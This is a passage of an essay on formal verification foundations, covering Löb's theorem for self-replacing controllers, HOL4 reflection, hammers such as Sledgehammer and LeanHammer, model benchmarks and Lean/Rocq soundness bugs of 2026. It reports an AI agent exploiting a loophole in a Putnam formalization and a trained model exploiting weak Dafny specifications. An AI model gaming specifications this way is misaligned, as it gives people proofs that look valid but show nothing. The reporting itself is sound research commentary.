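Consistency is a modest condition. Even ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" proves only true Π₁ statements, provided ZFC is consistent. But that theory also proves a false Σ₁ statement, that a search for a contradiction in ZFC eventually succeeds. A requirement such as "after every warning, the machine eventually cools" carries the same risk, because no finite run can refute it. To rely on a proof of it, we have to believe that the theory proves only true statements of that kind, which consistency doesn't guarantee. Adding a deadline, as in "the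 machine cools within five steps of every warning", makes the requirement Π₁ and is probably closer to what the engineers want.

For a Π₁ specification, then, a proof in higher-order logic depends on the weakest assumption of the three, because the consistency of Lean's theory implies that of ZFC, which implies that of higher-order logic. I doubt this should decide the choice of foundation, since few logicians expect a contradiction in any of them. Kang and Kim point out that the safety of each new program is a new unproved claim, whereas all proofs in T rely on the same claim that T is consistent, which logicians have studied for a century for the standard theories.

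### Löb's theorem and the self-approving system

Suppose the controller of the three-state machine replaces itself with a new controller c whenever it receives a proof in T of `Safe c`. The engineers want to verify this rule in advance, also in T, so they have to prove that for every c, if T proves `Safe c`, then `Safe c` is true.

Löb's theorem shows that they can't. Write □A for the formal statement "T proves A". The theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. So T can prove that a proof of A would be reliable only if it can prove A anyway. The derivation is short:

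1. Assume that T proves □A → A. By a standard self-reference construction, there is a sentence H that T proves equivalent to □H → A. In words, H says "if I am provable, then A".
2. Reason inside T and suppose □H. Then □H → A is provable, because it is equivalent to H. The statement □H is provable too, since one can check a proof mechanically. Putting the two together, A is provable. So T proves □H → □A.
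3. Combining this with the assumption □A → A, T proves □H → A.
4. But □H → A is equivalent to H, so T proves H. Checking that proof mechanically, T also proves □H.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves A.

Gödel's second theorem follows from applying Löb's theorem to a false statement such as 0 = 1. Consistency means that □(0 = 1) is false, which is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proves this implication, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1 and is therefore inconsistent.

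For the self-replacing controller, let A be `Safe c`. If T proves that the rule is reliable for every c, then T proves `Safe c` for every c, including `Safe reckless`. But T also proves `¬ Safe reckless` by calculating the failure probability, about 0.59, so T would be inconsistent.

If the system has an actual proof of `Safe c`, it can use that proof to conclude that c is safe, despite Löb's theorem. The difficulty is only in proving beforehand, inside T, that every proof that might arrive will be reliable. For the three-state machine, the system could instead calculate each new controller's failure probability, but for a large program, a proof may be the only strong evidence available.

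### Löb's theorem in Agda

In dependent type theory, Löb's theorem is about programs that run other programs. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein formalized it in *Löb's Theorem* (2016) using Agda, a dependently typed language related to Rocq and Lean. Propositions are types and proofs are programs, so □X becomes the type of source code for programs of type X. A function of type □X → X is an interpreter, because it runs that source code and returns the result. If every program in a language terminates and Löb's theorem holds for it, the language can't contain an interpreter for all of its own programs. With such an interpreter, Löb's theorem would produce a program of every type, including the empty type.

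The shortest of their three versions takes 12 lines. It adds Löb's theorem as a rule to a tiny language and shows in Agda that the language remains consistent. The second takes about a hundred lines and derives the theorem from an assumption about self-reference. The third needs only a function that turns source code into a quotation of that code.

The sentence H works like a program that prints its own source code. Such a program contains a template with a hole, and fills the hole with a quotation of the template. With dependent types, the template's type has to describe what fits in the hole, which is itself a template with a hole, so a naive definition gives an infinitely long type. Gross and colleagues avoid this by hiding the type of the hole in a dependent pair. Classical proofs avoid it by encoding formulas as plain numbers and checking afterwards whether they are well formed.

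Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players are two programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let A be "FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself". If A is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so □A → A holds by definition. By Löb's theorem, A is provable, and the two copies cooperate.

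### Reflection in HOL4

A stronger theory can prove what T can't prove about itself. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) puts this into practice in the proof assistant HOL4. The paper describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install updates. If the system accepts only updates that leave the update mechanism and its proof checker unchanged, the engineers have to show only once that proofs in T are reliable. To let updates change the mechanism, they need a way to repeat that argument.

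Kumar and others had already formalized higher-order logic inside HOL4 and proved that everything provable in this "inner HOL" is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar connected inner HOL to HOL4's own logic, "outer HOL". Their program takes a formula φ of outer HOL, constructs its inner copy, and proves that the copy is true in a specially built model exactly when φ is true. To build the model, the program goes through the user's definitions one by one and repeats them in inner HOL. It has about 1,800 lines, plus 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important unexpected difficulty was polymorphism. A polymorphic constant has a separate meaning at each type, and the model has to keep these meanings distinct.

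The result is a theorem of this form, for any φ that doesn't mention the type μ:

```
μ is strongly inaccessible, and larger than the basic infinite type
  ⟹ (inner HOL proves the copy of φ ⟹ φ)
```

The extra assumption is that some type μ has the size of an inaccessible cardinal. It is a hypothesis about a type variable, so users don't have to add an axiom to HOL4. The assumption is stronger than a model of higher-order logic requires, but Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. Gross and colleagues didn't need one because their languages were much weaker than Agda.

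By itself, this theorem covers only one generation. A proof in inner HOL can use only the ordinary axioms, so a successor's safety proof can't use the inaccessible type. If the successor has the same kind of replacement mechanism, its designers can't show that its own successors will be safe.

Fallenstein and Kumar get around this with a technique called model polymorphism, which counts the updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v and the versions it permits behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) mean, roughly, that μ sits at the top of a chain of t inaccessible cardinals. The system installs v only if inner HOL proves "for all t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v)". Fallenstein and Kumar can then conclude in outer HOL that LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every permitted successor v. Once the engineers have verified the rest of the current system, it follows that LCA(t + 1) implies the current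 system is safe for t + 1 updates. This is the same kind of statement that the system requires for its successors, so a successor can use the same argument, with one fewer cardinal and one fewer update to cover.

This approach requires LCA(t) to hold for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity, provides a model in which it does. Lean's axioms are slightly too weak to provide such a model. For any particular n, Lean can prove that there are n inaccessible cardinals, but a single type at the top of chains of every finite length would allow Lean to prove its own consistency.

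Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system to future work, and MIRI named toy models of agents as the next goal. Their theorem for repeated updates applies only to safety properties without type variables. The most useful outcome may have been practical experience, since Fallenstein had worried that purely mathematical work would give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie.

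The fixed replacement mechanism seems the better choice for most systems. If safety is a Π₁ statement, the engineers need only assume that T is consistent, as anyone who relies on proofs in T already does. If the mechanism accepted only proofs in higher-order logic, they could verify it in Lean without a new axiom, because Lean's theory can prove higher-order logic consistent.

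## How much of the proving can be automated

A system that installs a successor only if it has a safety proof needs a way to find such proofs. Much of this work is routine. The proof for a large controller may contain thousands of steps as simple as "an admissible controller switches off a failed machine", and the choice of foundation affects how easily a program can fill them in.

### Sledgehammer, step by step

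By the early 2000s, automatic provers for first-order logic could do far more than the proof search built into Isabelle. In first-order logic, "for all" and "there is" range over objects, not over functions or sets of objects. Paulson and colleagues built Sledgehammer so that users could call these provers with a mouse click, without having to trust them. It was the first hammer, a tool that sends a goal to outside provers and turns any proof they find into one that the proof assistant accepts.

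Take this goal from the Isabelle version of the three-state machine:

```
admissible c ⟹ c Failed = Off
```

An Isabelle session can contain more than 100,000 facts, too many for the provers to handle, so Sledgehammer begins by choosing which to send. One filter selects facts that share symbols with the goal, then facts that share symbols with those. Another learns from old proofs which facts helped with similar goals. According to *HybridProver* (2025), hundreds of facts typically remain. Only three matter here: the definition of `admissible`, the equation `allowed Failed = {Off}`, and the theorem that x ∈ {a} implies x = a.

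The next step is translation. The variable c stands for a function, which first-order logic doesn't allow. Sledgehammer therefore treats c as an ordinary object and introduces a symbol `app` for applying it to an argument. Sets become objects too. The result is roughly:

```
∀s. member(app(c, s), allowed(s))
allowed(failed) = single(off)
∀x a. member(x, single(a)) → x = a
app(c, failed) ≠ off
```

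Several provers search at once for a contradiction, so the last line is the negation of the goal. Substituting `failed` for s in the first line and using the second line gives member(app(c, failed), single(off)). By the third line, app(c, failed) = off, which contradicts the last line.

Finally, Isabelle has to rebuild the proof. The outside provers' output is hard to interpret and often ambiguous, so Sledgehammer mainly extracts the facts that the proof used. A smaller prover inside Isabelle, metis, then searches again using only those facts, and the kernel checks its steps. The user sees a line such as `by (metis admissible_def allowed.simps(3) singletonD)` and clicks to insert it.

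Metis is weaker than the outside provers, so this last step can fail. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) makes the step easier by also giving metis the values that the outside proof substituted, such as `Failed` for s. In a test on 5,000 goals from the Archive of Formal Proofs, the outside provers found 3,373 proofs for Isabelle to rebuild.

Sledgehammer is poor at induction. The lemma that a failed machine stays failed needs induction on the number of steps, so the user types the induction command and calls Sledgehammer on the two cases it produces. People normally work with Sledgehammer this way. *Thor* (2022) shows a proof that √2 is irrational in which a person wrote only the intermediate claims, such as b ≠ 0 and b² ≠ 0, and left Sledgehammer to find the facts that justify them.

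### What happens to the types

The four translated lines don't include the types of s (a state) and x (an action). A translator can add these types, but they can often be left out because in simple type theory every term's type is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on any value.

Leaving out types can lead the provers to invalid proofs. If a type has only one element, "x = y for all x and y" is true of that type. Without the types, it means that all objects are equal, including `run` and `cool`, and the provers can prove anything from it. But metis and the kernel work with the original, typed facts, so such a proof wastes time but never gets into Isabelle. Some provers, including Vampire and Zipperposition, now accept higher-order logic directly, which leaves less to translate.

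Set theory is even closer to the logic the provers use, because ZFC is itself a first-order theory. Mizar's soft types become conditions like "x is a real number". In 2015 Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban reported a hammer that proved 40% of the theorems in Mizar's library. By 2023 Jan Jakubův, Urban and colleagues had raised this to about 60%, or 75% when the provers received exactly the facts that the human proofs used. The drawback, which Lamport and Paulson described, is that the provers have to establish all those conditions themselves.

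TLA+ has a similar problem with arithmetic. Its proof system sends most goals to SMT solvers, which combine logical search with built-in procedures for integers, arrays and other common data. A solver's addition works only on its own integer type, but a TLA+ variable can hold any value. Stephan Merz and Hernán Vanzetto therefore designed an encoding that puts all TLA+ values in one type, embeds the solver's integers in it, and adds an axiom that TLA+ addition agrees with the solver's on those integers. If the hypotheses include x ∈ Int, the encoder can often give x the solver's integer type directly. This adds types to an untyped language, much as Lamport and Paulson proposed, except that the user doesn't see them. Unlike Sledgehammer, the TLA+ proof system accepts the solver's answer without rebuilding a proof.

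Dependent types require the most work. *Lean-auto* (2025) describes a translator that first reduces Lean to plain dependent type theory and then converts the problem to higher-order logic by replacing general statements with particular instances. In the Lean version of the three-state machine, `Action .normal` and `Action .strained` can become two unrelated simple types. But neither `Action s`, with a variable `s`, nor the type of controllers has a direct counterpart in higher-order logic.

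Empty types also cause trouble. Outside provers assume that every type has a member, as HOL does, but Lean's types can be empty. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) describes a tool that first searches briefly for a member. If it doesn't find one, it runs Vampire anyway on the assumption that a member exists. If Vampire's proof uses the assumption, the tool tries to prove the goal separately for an empty type and then combines the two proofs.

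### Hammers for Rocq and Lean

Rocq has had a hammer, CoqHammer, for years, while Lean got its first general one in 2025. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, trained a small language model to turn goals and facts into lists of numbers, so that each goal's list is close to those of the facts useful for proving it. The selected facts go to a search tool inside Lean and, through Lean-auto, to Zipperposition. If Zipperposition finds a proof, a smaller prover called Duper tries to find it again in Lean.

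LeanHammer proved 33.3% of 500 Mathlib theorems that Zhu and colleagues had kept out of the training data. When given exactly the facts used in the human proofs, it proved 43.0%. Better fact selection would therefore help, but LeanHammer failed to prove more than half of the theorems even with those facts. Some of these used dependent types that Lean-auto can't translate, and others needed induction or arithmetic. Duper rarely failed to rebuild a proof that Zipperposition had found.

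Bodingbauer and Kovács rebuild proofs differently, by extending Vampire to record exactly what it does at each step and having Lean replay each step as a small lemma. Their tool, Vampire-Hammer, proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems, or 49%, in ten seconds each. The other tools they tested, which run inside Lean, together proved 103,696. Vampire-Hammer proved 21,158 theorems that none of the others did.

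One of those other tools is `grind`, which uses methods from SMT solvers. It tracks which terms are equal, applies library theorems that match them, and has built-in procedures for arithmetic. For fixed-width machine integers, `bv_decide` turns the goal into a problem about individual bits and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold.

The next table lists the main success rates. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) reports the Sledgehammer figure, which comes from a test by Böhme and Nipkow. The CoqHammer figure comes from *QED at Large* (2020).

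| Hammer | Test set | Year | Who chose the facts | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | 1,240 goals from Isabelle theories | 2010 | the hammer | 48% |
| CoqHammer | Coq's standard library | 2018 | the hammer | 44.5% |
| Mizar hammer | Mizar's library | 2023 | the hammer | about 60% |
| LeanHammer | 500 Mathlib theorems | 2025 | the hammer | 33.3% |
| Vampire-Hammer | 196,083 Mathlib theorems | 2026 | the human proofs | 49% |

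These percentages can't be used to rank the foundations because the tests differed. The Sledgehammer tests included single steps of longer proofs, while the Lean tests used whole theorems. Böhme and Nipkow ran three provers for two minutes each, and Vampire-Hammer had ten seconds but was given the relevant facts. *QED at Large* adds that even a fairly measured success rate on a finished library is a poor guide to a project in progress, where people keep reformulating their goals.

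*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. A verification condition is a formula that a program verifier generates, and proving all of them shows that the program is correct. Xu and colleagues took 600 conditions from verified projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. They removed hints that people had added for the automatic provers, then translated the conditions into Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, using about 800 hand-written rules for each language. Isabelle's Sledgehammer proved 18.00% of the conditions and Rocq's CoqHammer proved 5.67%. They didn't test a Lean hammer.

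The foundation accounts for only part of this large gap. The formulas came from Why3, a verifier whose logic is simple type theory, so they were already closer to Isabelle's logic than to Coq's. Sledgehammer also called eight outside provers, while CoqHammer called only four.

### Refuting a specification before proving it

Many goals are false as first written, and searching for a proof of a false goal wastes time. Isabelle has two tools that look for counterexamples. Quickcheck runs the definitions on random or systematically chosen small values. Nitpick limits each type to a few elements and uses a SAT solver to look for a case where the goal fails, so it also works for definitions that can't be executed.

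For example, the lemma that a failed machine stays failed is false without the hypothesis `admissible c`. There are only 27 functions from states to actions, so a program can quickly find a counterexample by trying them all on short executions. One counterexample is the controller that runs the machine in every state.

Such a tool would also have exposed the flaw in the risk-ratio specification `AtMostDouble` by refuting the claim that the reckless controller violates it. A user would have to test a shorter run, say of 10 steps, because `fail` calls itself three times per step and evaluating it directly for 100 steps would take about 3¹⁰⁰ calls.

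TLC, the model checker for TLA+, works outwards from the initial states through every reachable state. If a state violates a required property, TLC prints the steps that led to it, usually by a shortest route. TLC ignores probabilities, so if the property is "the machine never fails", it reports the run Normal, Strained, Failed for any controller, however unlikely that run is. TLC is more helpful with the mistyped condition c[s] = Allowed[s]. It doesn't encode numbers as sets, and it stops with an error when it has to compare an action with a set of actions, so in practice it does some of the type checking that TLA+ lacks.

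Lean's closest equivalent to Quickcheck is a tactic called `plausible`, which tests a goal on random values. Dependent types can keep such a tester from wasting attempts on inadmissible controllers. Only two of the 27 functions in Isabelle are admissible, so a simple random tester of a lemma about admissible controllers discards most of its attempts, and the proportion grows with the number of states. In Lean, every value of the type `Controller` is admissible, but the user may have to write the program that generates such values.

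`bv_decide` also reports counterexamples, but some can be spurious. The release notes for Lean 4.34 give an example (Lean, 2026). The hypotheses are that d equals a combination of a and b, and that the two highest bits of g(d) are zero, where g is an unknown function. The goal is to prove that one of those bits is also zero when g is applied to the combination. On its own, `bv_decide` treats the two values of g as unrelated and reports a counterexample. Since September 2026, it can run inside `grind`, which first proves that the two values are equal, so the proof succeeds.

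### Language models on the same problems

Language models can do what hammers can't, such as choosing an induction or inventing a lemma. If they could do this equally well in every proof assistant, automation would matter less in choosing a foundation.

The models of 2025 proved few of the 600 verification conditions in any of the three proof assistants. With eight attempts per problem, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.1 proved 6.25% in Isabelle, 3.17% in Rocq and 1.67% in Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which its developers trained specifically for Lean, reached 3.00%, although it solves more than half of a standard set of competition problems at the first attempt. The formulas are long and deeply nested, but many attempts failed for trivial reasons, such as the syntax errors in over 24% of the Isabelle proofs. AI agents have since written far longer proofs, so these scores are a poor guide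 to current models, but it is still interesting that Lean came last even though it has more training data than the other two.

The order differs on other tests. *MATP-BENCH* (2025) tested models on problems that combine text with diagrams. They solved 4.71% in Isabelle, about the same in Lean, and considerably more in Coq. The paper suggests that Isabelle's structured proofs, though easy for people to read, have strict rules that are hard for models to follow.

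*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) compared Lean with two program verifiers, Dafny and Verus, which send most proof steps to an SMT solver. It used equivalent specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in both Verus and Lean. The Lean specifications were sometimes unnatural because they had to match the others. The scores exclude solutions that an AI judge rejected for cheating or implementing a simpler algorithm. Including them would raise GPT-5.3 Codex's score in Lean to 23.4%.

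An earlier and larger test, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), found the same order, with scores of 82.2% for Dafny, 44.2% for Verus and 26.8% for Lean. Zhao and colleagues object that its tasks differed between languages. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) later reported a much higher score on 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5.4, working as an agent that could search Mathlib, read Lean's error messages and try again, solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 model calls per task.

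The 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, offers a comparison of Rocq and Lean. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 10 of the 12 problems in Rocq, which took 17.7 hours of computing and cost about $1,760. Rocq's standard automation alone solved none of them. Another agent based on Claude had proved all 12 in Lean.

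One of the ten proofs was worthless at first. The problem concerned a game that a player loses by having no legal move, but the formal statement allowed a strategy that never moves. The agent used this loophole to prove the theorem trivially. When Baudart and colleagues asked it to close the loophole, it spent about nine hours on a strengthened statement before concluding that the encoding was flawed. They then pointed it to a better formalization in Lean, which it translated into Rocq and proved within about an hour.

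Training can make a model more likely to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its program and proof. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the model had learned to exploit weak specifications. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model revise its answers, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

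### The foundation, the data or the tools

The foundation does not appear to largely decide how well models do. If it did, Rocq and Lean, whose logics are closely related, should get similar scores, and Isabelle should stand apart. But Rocq beat both Lean and Isabelle in one test. In another, Isabelle led with one model, and with a second it roughly tied with Rocq.

Changes in tooling, by contrast, have large effects even when the foundation stays the same. In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026) had an AI model redesign the interface through which agents use Rocq, keeping a feature only if smaller models solved more problems with it. On 244 competition problems, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 54% when it could only run the Rocq compiler and 88% with the new interface. All four models tested gained at least 30 percentage points. Rocq's ordinary automation solved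 only 21% of the problems by itself, so it doesn't explain the whole gain. Tan found a similar effect in Lean, where breaking problems into parts and repairing failed proofs raised one model's score on a small set from 46.2% to 69.2%.

The advantage of training data is harder to measure. Viennot and colleagues chose Rocq partly because many Lean solutions are already online, where models may have seen them. A set of "Lean-ism hints" helped their Rocq agents, which suggests that models slip into Lean's idioms when they write Rocq. In Lean itself, their interface solved 33% of problems and an established one solved 42%, though theirs was cheaper per solved problem. They can't rule out that the model had been trained with the established interface. But *A benchmark for vericoding* attributes Lean's low score to training that consisted mostly of mathematics, which suggests that more data helps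 only if it resembles the task.

No published test varies only the foundation. Such a test would require the same model, budget and interface quality, libraries of similar coverage, and statements that are natural in each system. So far, the best-supported effect of the foundation is on translation to outside provers, where dependent types cause identifiable failures. Jiang and colleagues point out that even a label such as "highly automated" depends on the subject, the library, the tools and the time allowed.

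### Is anything comparable to Sledgehammer?

In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson writes that "there is nothing comparable to sledgehammer". That was a fair comparison with hammers for dependent type theory at the time. Sledgehammer proved three times as many verification conditions as CoqHammer, and LeanHammer was new. Vampire-Hammer appeared later and narrows the gap, since it uses Vampire, which is also one of Sledgehammer's provers. But it doesn't yet search the whole library for relevant facts, and nobody has compared it with Sledgehammer on the same goals. Paulson's claim is weaker as a comparison with hammers for set theory, given the Mizar hammer's results.

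The claim no longer holds for automation in general. Sledgehammer outperformed every language model in the test by Xu and colleagues, but those models were from 2025. Sledgehammer can't do the kind of work that agents now do in Rocq and Lean, such as finding the main idea of a Putnam proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) calls Sledgehammer's performance on systems software "far from satisfactory".

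In the same work, a language model explores possible proof steps in Isabelle. If it runs out of time, the system picks the most promising unfinished goals and passes them to Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer remains useful because it can often finish a goal that the model has simplified, even when it couldn't solve the original. *Thor* had already combined a language model with Sledgehammer in 2022. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), a model turns an informal proof into a formal outline, and automatic provers fill the gaps.

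A language model with access to a hammer can prove less than the hammer alone. Minilang, a language model that uses Sledgehammer, proved 2.08% of the verification conditions on the first attempt and 11.46% within eight attempts, while Sledgehammer alone proved 18.00%. A system that tried Sledgehammer first and called the model only when Sledgehammer failed would have done better than Minilang.

Paulson also uses Sledgehammer to tidy up Claude's proofs, which tend to be messy and too detailed. If AI can easily translate readable proofs from one proof assistant to another, as Paulson believes, people can worry less about which one they choose. The Putnam agent's translation from Lean to Rocq is a small example, though the agent had to find the Rocq proof itself.

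## How far the checker can be trusted

Mistakes by a hammer or a language model do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad proofs, but nothing similarly protects users from the kernel's own mistakes. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. This is usually a proof of `False`, the proposition that has no proofs, from which every other proposition follows, including `Safe reckless`. In 2026, AI systems found soundness bugs in both Rocq and Lean.

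### Keeping the theorem or keeping the proof

In the 1970s Robin Milner's group in Edinburgh built a proof assistant called LCF and designed the programming language ML for it. ML lets programmers declare an abstract type, whose values only a few chosen functions can create. In LCF the abstract type was the type of theorems, and the chosen functions were the rules of inference. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle still work this way. Here is a simplified piece of HOL Light's kernel, as the rest of the system sees it:

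```
type thm                           (* only the kernel can make one *)
val REFL   : term -> thm           (* t = t *)
val TRANS  : thm -> thm -> thm     (* from s = t and t = u, get s = u *)
val ASSUME : term -> thm           (* p, on the assumption p *)
```

Users can write a program of any length that searches for a proof of the failure bound on the three-state machine. If the program returns a value of type `thm`, that value is a theorem, because only the logic's axioms and inference rules can create values of that type. The system can then discard the intermediate steps. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, quotes the preface of the 1979 book on LCF, which describes this as an important practical gain because large proofs "tended to clog up the working space".

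Lean and Rocq follow the de Bruijn criterion. They keep the proof term, which users can export and check with an independently written program. Metamath also allows independent checking because its database contains every step of every proof.

Supporters of the two designs sometimes disparage each other. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) detects "a feeling of moral superiority" in people who ask whether Isabelle stores its proofs. Paulson also finds it odd that Lean stores its proofs, since Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable.

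The designs differ in what one has to trust. An LCF system relies on its programming language to protect the theorem type from all the other code in the same process. Older versions of OCaml, the language of HOL Light, let programs overwrite the characters of a string, so a program could rename a constant inside a finished theorem, though no honest user would do that. If the proof is stored in a file, a sceptic can check it on another machine, using a checker that has never executed any of the author's code.

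### What the kernel has to handle

Harrison's *Formal Proof* describes a formal proof as one whose language allows only "a fixed repertoire of stylized steps". The size of this repertoire depends heavily on the foundation.

| System | What the kernel handles | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath | substitution of expressions for variables (the axioms of ZFC are part of the data) | a few hundred lines in the shortest checkers |
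| HOL Light | ten rules of inference, plus rules for defining constants and types | 400 lines of OCaml |
| Lean | dependent functions, universes, inductive types, definitional equality, quotients, large numbers | a couple of thousand lines of C++ |
| Rocq | much the same without quotients, plus pattern matching, recursive functions and modules | well over 10,000 lines of OCaml |

The figure for Lean is Henrik Böving's estimate from a 2024 discussion among Lean users, so it predates the checks the developers added in 2026. None of the figures includes the compiler or the runtime, which also have to work.

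The three-constructor type `State` shows where the extra work comes from. Lean's kernel accepts the declaration `inductive State` directly and generates a recursor, the rule for defining functions and doing proofs by cases on the new type. It also generates equations for computing with the recursor. An incorrect recursor can make the logic inconsistent. In Isabelle/HOL, the command `datatype` runs outside the kernel. It defines the new type as a subset of an existing one and proves the rule for case analysis as a theorem. A mistake in that command may cause an error message or a useless type, but it can't cause a contradiction.

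Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes this choice in Bertrand Russell's terms, as one between "theft", which is postulating what one wants, and "honest toil", which is deriving it. To derive an inductive definition, one turns it into an operator on sets and takes the smallest set that the operator leaves unchanged. Deriving a recursive function takes longer, since one starts from a relation with no infinite descending chains and proves by induction along it that the function exists. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks and understands why implementers avoid it. But once somebody has done it, pattern matching, records and recursion all lie outside the kernel.

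Arithmetic raises the same issue. Calculating the careful controller's failure probability exactly involves fractions whose denominators can have about 250 digits. In HOL Light, a program outside the kernel has to derive each sum and product from the rules, which is slow. Lean's kernel passes large natural numbers to GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, so a bug in GMP could lead Lean to accept a false theorem. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean unsound in corner cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2.

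### The soundness bugs of 2026

In March 2026 Stérin had a team of AI agents look for proofs of `False`. They found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel and three in independent checkers for Lean. Stérin had given the agents more precise hints for Rocq, so the experiment doesn't show that Lean's kernel was safer than Rocq. In July, a proof of `False` was found in Lean's official kernel too.

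The first fix came on 22 July. Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) credit the bug's discovery to Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug was fairly harmless, because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance, and it contained none of the placeholders that Lean users write for missing steps. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan (the blogger kirancodes) reduced the proof to a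 short proof of `False`, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

The bug was in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types, which use themselves inside another type, such as a tree that contains a list of trees. The kernel failed to type-check certain parameters of these types. People were more surprised that the disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did make the missing check, but the version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated bug, and the disproof used both bugs. Bailey's project had fixed nanoda's bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) advise anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

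More soundness bugs were found in August, mainly because Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used the company's internal models to look for bugs in the kernel. The next table lists the soundness bugs above together with those in the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) and 4.33.1. The three bugs in the last rows are the ones that the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 list first.

| Version | Kind of fault | Did nanoda accept the bogus proof? |
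|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | stray variable in a definition | not reported |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | missing type check for nested inductive types | an older version did |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | failure to notice that a universe might be `Prop` | no |
| 4.33.0 | name clash in the handling of nested inductive types | no |
| 4.33.0 | fault in the module system | no |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | answers about definitional equality that depended on earlier questions | no |
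| 4.33.1 | faulty test for whether something is a proposition | yes |
| 4.33.1 | overflow in a counter that manages memory | no |

Two of these stem from peculiarities of dependent type theory described earlier. To save time, the kernel grouped terms that had compared as equal and treated all terms in a group as equal to each other, although Lean's definitional equality isn't transitive. The faulty test for propositions disabled a guard against extracting data from proofs.

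Five of the eight faults involve features that HOL Light's kernel lacks, namely inductive types, universes, definitional equality by computation and special rules for proofs. The other three could occur in almost any system. All eight seem to need deliberately constructed input, so they were unlikely to affect someone writing ordinary Lean code in good faith.

Lean can also mislead its users when the kernel is fine. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean displays its check marks next to an absurdly short proof of the theorem. The cause was a memory fault in a function that extracts substrings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

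### The record of Isabelle and the HOL systems

Simple type theory has had soundness bugs too. In 2015 Kunčar and Popescu showed that Isabelle accepted some circular definitions, in which the meaning of a constant depended on a type and the type depended on the constant. Each definition looked harmless alone, but together they led to a contradiction. Isabelle's developers then added a check for such circles. Isabelle also works on many proofs in parallel and lets later proofs use a lemma before its own proof is finished, and users found a way to exploit this to make the reasoning circular.

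In the mailing-list exchange about that problem, Makarius Wenzel and Paulson disagreed on how to respond. Wenzel, who maintains Isabelle, wants a separate checker for Isabelle/HOL proofs and says he raises the question whenever he meets people who could build one. He would like it to be written in a language other than Isabelle's own and based on a definition of higher-order logic that all the HOL systems share. Paulson replied that there is a totally different way of looking at correctness. In the 2026 post, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and says that Isabelle has had more bugs than those two, though still few.

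Nobody seems to have used AI agents to search the HOL systems for bugs, as Stérin and Selsam did with Rocq and Lean. The HOL systems' good record may be due to their small kernels, or to fewer people having tried to break them. Lean's history suggests caution about relying on a clean record. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* points out that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history, and Stérin's agents found nothing in Lean 4's official kernel four months before the Collatz affair. HOL Light's 400-line kernel is a stronger reason for confidence than its record, because one person can read the whole kernel in an afternoon.

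### Smaller kernels or more of them

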